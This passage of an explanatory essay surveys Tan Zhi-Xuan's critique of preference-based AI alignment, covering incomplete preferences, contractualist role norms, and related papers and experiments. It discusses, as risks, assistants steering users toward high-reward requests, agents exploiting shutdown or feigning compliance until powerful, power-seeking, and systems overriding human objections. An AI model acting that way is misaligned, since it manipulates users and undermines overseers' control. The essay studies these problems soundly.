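Here s is the situation and a is the action. Suppose Ann promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, Ben made no promise, and both stay at home that day. If the program's description of the situation leaves out the past, Ann and Ben are in the same situation, so staying at home must get the same score for both. A score of −5 would penalize Ben for breaking a promise he never made, while a score of 0 would fail to penalize Ann for breaking hers. A designer can add "has promised to help" to the description, but has to know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

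A utility function over whole histories can value promise-keeping directly, but it is too flexible to learn from behaviour alone. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may well prefer apples. But a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else also fits perfectly, and it cannot predict what they will buy next. Xuan and colleagues suggest formalisms between these extremes, such as reward machines, which keep a small record of what has happened so far.

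Neither kind of function can represent incommensurable values. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better, yet not think them equally good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains how to tell the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be torn if the egg comes with a dollar. No set of numbers can represent this, because the album would need the same number as the egg both with and without the dollar, while the egg with the dollar must have a higher number than the egg alone. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and preferences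 with such gaps are incomplete.

There is some evidence that people have such gaps. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, reports two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Some of them may just have been undecided. An economist could also reply that a utility function is only an approximation. That is a good reply for everyday choices like buying groceries, and Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks where people willingly trade quality against cost, but it is less reassuring for hard choices. For example, an assistant that scores two careers at 71 and 70 will push the user towards the first, even if the user has no preference between them.

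Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, then decide. Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats. She first evaluates each by separate standards, such as cost, beauty and closeness to her mother. Then she commensurates these values, weighing them against each other as far as she can. She may decide that a good view is worth $50 a month but be unable to put a price on living near her mother. Finally she picks a flat, using a ranking that may be incomplete. A program with this model keeps her reasons separate, so it can infer that she may reconsider if her mother moves away.

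The evaluations can be complicated. For example, to judge whether an act was helpful, the program has to infer what the other person was trying to do and then whether the act helped them do it. Xuan and colleagues thought language models already captured the rough meaning of many such concepts, and suggested building those meanings into a more structured model of how people decide. The proposal is still a sketch, and most of the difficulty is in the second stage. They mention ways to represent a trade-off, such as ranking one value absolutely above another or setting a minimum for a value, but do not explain how people decide which trade-off to make.

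### Money pumps

Many alignment researchers accept that people fall short of expected utility theory but have assumed that advanced AI systems will follow it. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of these is completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. The usual argument for completeness is that an agent without it can be money-pumped, meaning led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

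Suppose an agent has $100 and cannot rank a certain holiday against either $100 or $90. It knows that it will be offered the holiday for its $100, and then offered $90 to give the holiday up. It may accept both offers, because each time it doesn't prefer what it already has, and end up with $90 instead of $100. An agent with complete preferences would avoid this loss. It would refuse the $90 if it valued the holiday at $100 or more, and refuse the first trade if it valued the holiday at less.

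Thornley pointed out that the agent with gaps doesn't have to make both trades. It only needs a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up $100 for the holiday, it refuses to trade the holiday for $90. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred $90 to the holiday.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposed a rule under which the agent compares whole plans. In the example, its plans end with $100, the holiday or $90. It rules out $90 because $100 is better, and picks either of the others. The rule also prevents missed gains. If the second offer were $110, the agent would not keep its $100, because making both trades would leave it with more. Petersen proved that agents following this rule avoid both kinds of mistake, even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

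The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. He accepts the principle that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead, which Thornley's agent violates. The agent refuses to sell the holiday for $90 if it paid $100, but might accept $90 if it had won the same holiday in a raffle. Taking into account how it got the holiday never makes the agent act against its preferences, and it prevents the loss. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the principle is doubtful and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Thornley himself argues only that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences.

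Training could produce complete preferences even if rationality doesn't require them. Smart and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that language models conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory as they become more capable. Smart and colleagues find this unsurprising, since developers train the models according to those axioms. If that explains the result, it also suggests that models won't have incomplete preferences unless developers aim for them.

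Xuan and colleagues have other objections to expected utility as a standard. Exact maximisation is often too hard to compute. The theory also rules out very little by itself, because any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function. Most importantly for them, it gives no guidance on which preferences are worth having, such as how much to value animal lives.

### Should an agent fill its gaps?

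An agent can avoid sure losses and still do worse than it could. In "Why Not Subagents?", John Wentworth and David Lorell treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents that makes a trade only if none of them objects. They argue that the subagents would gain by agreeing to complete their preferences. Suppose one subagent cares only about money and the other only about days of holiday. They will get one offer, equally likely to be $300 in exchange for one day or three days in exchange for $100. Without an agreement, one of them vetoes whichever offer comes. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, they gain $100 and one day on average, so both expect to benefit. The agent then acts as if a day is worth between $33 and $300. With enough different offers, the best agreements narrow this range to a single price, which makes the agent's preferences complete.

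Xuan replied that the argument works only if trades are reversible and there are several opportunities to make them. In Xuan's example, John and David are on a desert island, and neither would trade his life for the other's. If a rescue boat might come with room for only one of them, Xuan expected that bargaining would break down and one would kill the other. Xuan thought many choices are similarly irreversible, including how to live one's life and what kind of society to live in.

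This reply is only partly convincing. In the holiday example, only one offer comes and nobody can undo the trade, but both subagents still benefit on average from agreeing beforehand. John and David could also draw lots before the boat arrives, which would give each an even chance and avoid a fight that might kill both. They need a binding agreement, made before either knows who will lose. A machine may be able to bind itself more easily than two frightened men could. Still, drawing lots would not show that one man's life is worth a certain amount of the other's.

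Petersen rejects the claim that incomplete preferences make agents choose worse strategies. An agent that compares whole plans can accept both offers in the holiday example because the plan is better for both subagents. To answer the worry that such an agent will end up behaving as if its preferences were complete, Petersen describes a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

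An alignment researcher who debated the paper with Xuan online in 2024 thought this kind of incompleteness was useless. If designers would be happy with any of several complete sets of preferences, they could pick one themselves instead of leaving the agent to pick one just before it acts. Xuan thought the important cases were ones where an agent doesn't know whether someone will shut it down or give it a different task, because a gap in its preferences could then remove its reason to interfere with that decision.

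### One user over time

Changing preferences would be a problem for the third thesis even if everyone's preferences were complete. If someone changes their mind after learning a fact, an assistant can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. This doesn't help when neither set of preferences is better informed. Suppose a lawyer is considering life in a monastery. After ten years there, she would be glad she had left the law, but after ten more years in the law, she would be glad she had stayed. Following her current preferences would favour the career she already has. An assistant judged on her later satisfaction could do well by changing her preferences to ones that are easy to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the standard methods as all representing preferences by a single objective whose authority does not change over time.

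Preferences also depend on other people. A parent wants a child to do well for the child's sake, and a program can represent this by including the child's utility in the parent's. But preferences alone don't show whether another person's influence is good. A young woman may say she doesn't want to study because her family would never allow it. Taking her at her word may reinforce the restriction, while ignoring what she says would be paternalistic. Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant needs a standard of good assistance as well as information about its user's preferences.

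An assistant that handles many kinds of request may also have an incentive to influence which requests it gets. Suppose its designers score each answer according to the type of request and train it to maximise the total. It averages 9 points for formatting a table and 4 for helping with a tax dispute. A user who brings five of each gives it 5 × 9 + 5 × 4 = 65 points. If it persuades her to drop three of the disputes and ask for three more tables, it gets 8 × 9 + 2 × 4 = 80 points, but she still has three unresolved disputes. Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. Scoring each type of request separately doesn't remove the incentive, because the assistant is still trained to maximise the total.

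They suggest making the assistant's preferences complete only within a fixed schedule of requests. Given five tables and five disputes, it would prefer a total of 65 to a total of 60, so it would still try to do each task well. But it would have a preferential gap between any outcome with that schedule and any outcome with eight tables and two disputes. 80 points would no longer count as an improvement on 65, so it would have no incentive to steer the user. The idea adapts Thornley's proposal for agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown, since shutdown is like a switch to a context that never gives reward.

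A gap in the assistant's preferences is weaker than a preference for leaving the user alone, because it gives the assistant no reason to avoid steering her. Xuan and colleagues claim only that the assistant would have no reliable tendency to steer. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build incomplete preferences into a system at scale, and that developers may not need them if powerful AI systems stay limited to bounded tasks.

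The researcher who debated the paper with Xuan argued that the proposal would fail if an agent could commit itself in advance. Suppose an agent prefers a good result to a bad one but has a preferential gap between either result and shutting down. It learns which result it would get, which is good 90 per cent of the time, and by default shuts down half the time in either case. This gives a 45 per cent chance of a good result, 5 per cent of a bad one and 50 per cent of shutdown. The agent could instead commit to shutting down whenever the result would be bad, and 44.4 per cent of the time when it would be good. It would then have a 50 per cent chance of a good result, a 50 per cent chance of shutdown and no chance of a bad result. This is better by the agent's own standards and leaves the overall chance of shutdown unchanged, but the agent is now using shutdown to avoid bad results. Similarly,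 an assistant could keep its usual mix of requests while steering the user away from tax disputes whenever they looked difficult.

Xuan promised to think about the example and noted that Thornley had already acknowledged similar cases as a limitation of his proposal. The researcher preferred separate tools, each limited to its own task, but found the paper's arguments strong outside its discussion of expected utility.

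Later papers have mostly built on the critique. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, cites it as support for rejecting preference matching. Li extends it, arguing that developers also need to discuss what the preferences they collect should represent. In a hospital, for example, nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. An AI system trained on their pooled preferences could miss the difference between the two jobs.

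## The alternative: AI systems that follow agreed norms for their roles

In a 2022 talk at an effective altruism conference in Singapore, Xuan proposed that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, rather than simply maximise the satisfaction of preferences, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. Xuan called this contractualist AI alignment, after the view that right conduct follows principles that the people affected could agree to or could not reasonably reject. The main rival approach is to add up everyone's preferences and have AI maximise the total.

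### Why not add preferences up?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding. It assumes that every person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function represents what each of them prefers, and that the AI system satisfies the axioms too. It also assumes that everyone agrees about how likely each outcome is, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever every person does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

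U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The weights stay the same whatever the outcome, but the theorem doesn't fix their size. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a risk-neutral person with an equal chance of being anyone would count everyone equally.

Someone whose preferences have gaps has no such utility function, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Equal weights also need a common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten leaves their preferences unchanged but gives them ten times the influence on the total. Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing different people's utilities needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

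Even with agreed units, adding up gains and losses can favour a plan that someone has good reason to refuse. Suppose an AI system managing a block of flats could move night deliveries to a side entrance. Two tenants would gain 6 each from the quiet, and a third, who sleeps above the side entrance, would lose 10. The total is 6 + 6 − 10 = 2, so the system moves the deliveries. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism instead compares complaints one person at a time. The third tenant can reasonably reject the move because her loss of 10 exceeds the 6 that either of the others would miss out on if the deliveries stayed. A utilitarian will ask whether she could still reject it if a thousand tenants stood to gain 6 each. That is a hard case for Scanlon's approach, and Xuan and colleagues leave open exactly what makes an agreement fair.

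Developers who train chatbots with RLHF already pool the judgements of many raters, in a way that amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. The count ignores how strongly anyone feels. If most raters fail to notice an antisemitic trope, the model learns to treat it as harmless. Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people most exposed to a harm, or letting the strongest objection decide. They would also consider letting copyright holders veto a model that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

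They give two practical arguments against a single AI planner for all of humanity. The first is that it would have to infer billions of people's preferences and coordinate the world's production, and computing the best plan under uncertainty is intractable or even impossible. This is a weak argument against a planner that only has to find a good plan, and Xuan's later work also approximates an ideal that nobody can compute. The second argument, about incentives, is better. Any developer able to build such a planner needs investors and answers to a government, so it has little reason to give strangers abroad the same weight as its customers. A dominant developer might ignore an agreement too, but an agreement requires less, because the developer only has to expect some benefit for itself.

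### Roles and agreements

Xuan's alternative is a world of many AI systems with different norms. In the talk's examples, a smart energy grid should be efficient but also fair to all citizens, and an automated authority should explain its decisions and let people contest them. A personal assistant should protect its user's privacy and refuse to help with aggression towards others. People who disagree about what makes a good life might still agree on rules like these.

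For Xuan and colleagues, a good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one context carries over to another. It helps a user torn between two careers understand both, without saying which is better. It may put a user's lasting values ahead of a passing request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone and refuse to help.

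*Positive Alignment* (2026) adopts the idea that norms for a role may sometimes override preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts that raters' judgements express such norms. It adds that the usual training holds AI systems to the standard in place when developers collected the ratings, even as users and the world change.

A system therefore needs a way to handle cases its norms don't cover. Xuan compared the norms to an incomplete contract, an idea from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, and distinguished three levels of compliance. Suppose a care home's reception robot has a rule against visitors after eight. With mere compliance, it turns away a woman whose mother is dying. With wilful compliance, it infers an unwritten exception for emergencies. With enlightened compliance, it works out that the rule is meant to let residents sleep, and suggests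 to the staff that families who work late could use a lounge far from the bedrooms.

The staff would still make the decision. Xuan wanted AI systems to propose changes to norms and people to approve them. A system might favour norms that are easy for it to satisfy, so Xuan suggested separating the systems that propose norms from those that have to follow them.

Xuan also hoped that contractualist reasoning would discourage AI systems from seeking power. The idea comes from the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, in which nobody would want everyone to scale their effort up or down by the same factor. Suppose two people share a lake, and each hour of fishing brings in 12 fish, minus one for every hour the two fish in total. If both fish for three hours, they catch 18 each. If only one of them fished for four hours, that person would catch 20, but if both did, they would catch only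 16 each. Someone who asks "what if we both did this?" stops at three hours, even if they care only about their own catch. Xuan conjectured that unlimited power-seeking would fail the same test. But a system far more capable than its rivals might not be much worse off if they all sought power too, so the test may do least to restrain the most capable systems, which are the most important to restrain.

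People may also fail to agree. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow norms that people would accept if they did negotiate, and that groups whose systems barely affect each other could each run their own. When a system seriously harms or endangers outsiders, Xuan and colleagues can only hope that the parties will negotiate at least minimal safety standards. These cases include the catastrophic risks that worry many alignment researchers most.

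### Agents that learn norms by watching

Xuan, who signs papers as Tan Zhi-Xuan, and Ninell Oldenburg of the University of Copenhagen tested part of the proposal in a simulation. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), they put a newcomer into an orchard with three experienced agents. The agents were rewarded for eating apples, which grew back more slowly if the agents picked a patch bare or let the nearby river get dirty. The experienced agents followed five norms. For example, they didn't take apples from each other's territory, and the cleaner had to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty.

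The newcomer started with a list of 68 possible norms and a low probability for each. It assumed that the others wanted apples but also followed shared norms, so it took a passed-up apple as evidence of a norm. For example, if the territory norm starts at 5 per cent and would make a detour around someone's apples ten times as likely, one detour raises its probability to 34 per cent, a second to 84 and a third to 98. The newcomer adopted a norm once it was confident enough.

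The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions. It tended to conclude that the farmer had no duty to pay the cleaner, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had adopted were real. For example, it concluded that moving around while the river was very dirty was forbidden, because the others kept the river clean and it never saw anyone do this.

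Groups with the norms collected more apples and ruined fewer fields than groups without them. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones, prohibitions survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600. In another test, three agents that started without norms developed shared ones, many of which served no purpose.

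The experiment shows that assuming shared norms can make learning very fast. But the designers supplied the list of candidate norms, let every agent see everything and built the agents to favor compliance. The method also can't distinguish a useful norm from a pointless or oppressive one, because compliance looks the same in each case.

### Cheap substitutes for agreement

Even if people could agree on norms, they can't negotiate every time an AI system has to make a decision. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Xuan, 2025) proposes that systems approximate the agreement people would reach, and put more effort into it when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. A system could bring the people together, simulate their negotiation, use a rule that an earlier negotiation produced, or work out what would happen if everyone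 acted the same way.

To define the ideal, they suggest a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each person i, Δuᵢ is the gain in utility compared with having no agreement. Among arrangements that leave nobody worse off, the best has the highest product of gains:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

In the block of flats, the tenants could not agree to move the deliveries, because one of them would lose 10. Suppose the other two could compensate her fully, leaving a total gain of 2 to share. The sum of their gains is 2 however they divide it, but the product is highest when each of the three gets ⅔. The system then picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the effort of using it, including computing time and the trouble of asking people.

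This brings back the utility numbers that Xuan had criticised a year earlier. Subtracting a cost also makes the scale of those numbers matter. Doubling all three tenants' utilities doesn't change what they want, but it multiplies the product by eight and leaves the cost unchanged, so the system might choose a method with a higher cost. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one option and think much of their account would work with other standards, including what nobody could reasonably reject.

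They tested the idea by prompting four language models. The main test had 240 cases, such as an AI agent deciding whether to open a colleague's protected file without permission when it cannot reach the colleague. In the easy cases, breaking the rule brought a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the hard cases, breaking the rule benefited everyone, including the person it protected, so breaking it counted as the correct answer.

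All the prompts worked well on the easy cases. On the hard ones, models that Levine and colleagues told to follow rules often got the answer wrong, while models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but produced the most text. Models allowed to choose between the two methods fell in between, and were highly accurate on easy cases while producing less text. Models that just gave an answer produced little text and were reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases. Choosing a method helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

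Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what a negotiation would produce, so the models' high accuracy after simulating a negotiation mainly shows that they can apply the theory. Real cases are also less clear. An agent that opens a protected file because it expects the owner to agree has to guess the owner's interests, and it may guess wrong in its own favour.

### Objections

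One commenter on the talk thought that everything short of enlightened compliance was awful, because an AI system that follows rules literally will act like a petty lawyer and alienate people. On this view, good outcomes depend on understanding the spirit of a rule, which takes much the same work as learning human values. Xuan agreed that literal compliance is not enough and said a system should consider several interpretations of a norm and allow for missing terms. But Xuan expected most roles to come with implied limits on seeking power, which a system could learn without learning everyone's values. That seems right for a delivery robot, but the implied terms for running a company may cover a large part of ethics.

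The same commenter argued that norms made for humans may fail when AI systems follow them, much as they would in a society of octopuses. For example, lobbying a politician by letter is harmless when each letter takes an hour to write, but an AI system could send a million polite letters without breaking any rule. Xuan thought the problem would become serious only if AI ran most of the economy, and hoped that a gradual transition, unlike a fast one, would leave time to adjust the norms.

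Another commenter pointed out that a system could follow every norm until it was powerful enough to stop. Xuan replied that the talk was about what to aim for, and that getting a system to really adopt that aim was a separate problem that still mattered. Xuan was less worried about that problem than most alignment researchers, and linked this to working on symbolic methods. Because neural networks came to dominate instead, the objection is stronger now than in 2022.

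Agreement can also be unjust. If 60 per cent of a society approves of exploiting the other 40 per cent, an AI system that learns norms by majority rule would learn that exploitation is fine, and one that requires unanimity might learn nothing. Xuan's standard was what people would agree to after free discussion among equals, which rules out a simple majority vote. But bargaining can preserve an unfair starting point. Suppose two groups can share 100 if they cooperate, but without a deal one gets 60 and the other gets nothing. Nash's formula gives the stronger group 80 and the weaker one 20. A 2026 commentary on the psychological theory behind Levine and colleagues' proposal recommends a version centred on impartial deliberation, which could help because impartial people needn't accept the starting point. *Position* goes further and argues for a fixed moral floor, since negotiators with harmful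 values may end up endorsing those values, though somebody would still have to decide where the floor is.

Another commenter doubted that anyone understands society well enough to design roles for AI, and gave China as a counterexample to Confucian models. In the nineteenth century, China failed to create institutions that could withstand the European powers, and decades of conflict followed. But Japan's leaders then also had a largely Confucian education, and they rebuilt their institutions quickly, so China's failure is weak evidence against Confucianism. The broader doubt about designing roles is sound, because AI may change faster than people can negotiate norms for it.

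In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that an AI system with respectable moral principles could still be dangerous. Deontological theories, which base duties on more than good consequences, often forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent. Every life includes serious harm, and nobody consents to being born, so a powerful system might conclude that having children is wrong and try to prevent it, perhaps by persuading people to stop. Contractualism seems to rule this out because almost everyone would object, but a system certain of its principles might dismiss their objections as unreasonable.

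Role norms partly address the risk, since a scheduling assistant's role doesn't include reasoning about human extinction. The risk returns with enlightened compliance, in which a system looks for the principles behind its rules, so Xuan's requirement that people approve any change is an essential safeguard. Absolute bans on dangerous acts would be harder to apply. D'Alessandro points out that almost every act has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a system that avoided all such acts could do nothing, while any cut-off would be arbitrary.

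### The rules that developers publish

AI companies now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, and these resemble Xuan's proposal in some ways. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and that the company doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously, which is close to the idea of a limited role. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* describes an earlier revision as a deontological chain of command with five levels. D'Alessandro's argument has less force against such rules, because they are mostly about whose instructions count and aren't a complete moral theory.

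Anthropic has moved towards something like enlightened compliance. Its earlier constitution for its model Claude was a list of separate principles. *Claude's new constitution* explains that models need to understand the reasons for what Anthropic asks so that they can apply broad principles in new situations, though fixed rules can make their behaviour more predictable.

The biggest difference from Xuan's proposal is who sets the norms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks colleagues at Anthropic and external reviewers, and lists several Claude models among its contributors. One of the three goals behind OpenAI's document is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. People who dislike either set of rules can choose another product, but that doesn't give them a say in the rules or help people affected by others' use of AI systems. Collective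 Constitutional AI, a method that draws a model's principles from public deliberation, comes closer to what Xuan wants.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that plain text doesn't show how values relate to each other. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. This complaint is a different one, and it also applies to principles written by the public, such as "The AI should be fun", which came from one public exercise. They want "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for and what would count as improving it. Anthropic's later constitution partly meets the complaint by giving reasons for its principles, but the reasons are also text. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative is still mostly theoretical, with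 few working examples.

### What remains of Confucian and Buddhist thought

In the 2022 talk, Xuan suggested that the proposal could also be called Confucian AI alignment. In the *Analects*, a lord asks Confucius about government, and Confucius answers that the lord should act as a lord, the minister as a minister, the father as a father and the son as a son. Xuan took from this that a society works only if its members fulfil their roles, but rejected the patriarchal roles of imperial China. The passage fits awkwardly with contractualism, because nobody negotiates the duties of a son. Xuan acknowledged that contractualism has very different roots from Confucianism.

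The later papers drop the comparison, and their arguments for agreed norms don't rely on Confucian or Buddhist sources. Xuan and colleagues base their case on Western philosophers such as Scanlon and John Rawls, while Levine and colleagues draw on Nash, Kant and recent psychology. One Confucian idea reappears without being labeled Confucian. Edelman and colleagues argue that bowing in greeting is part of what it means to express respect in some settings, and that a list of preferences can't capture this. Xuan had made the same point about li in 2020, drawing on Elizabeth Anderson, whose work the later papers also cite. The later papers contain nothing comparable to the Buddhist proposal that an agent should choose its concepts to suit a purpose.
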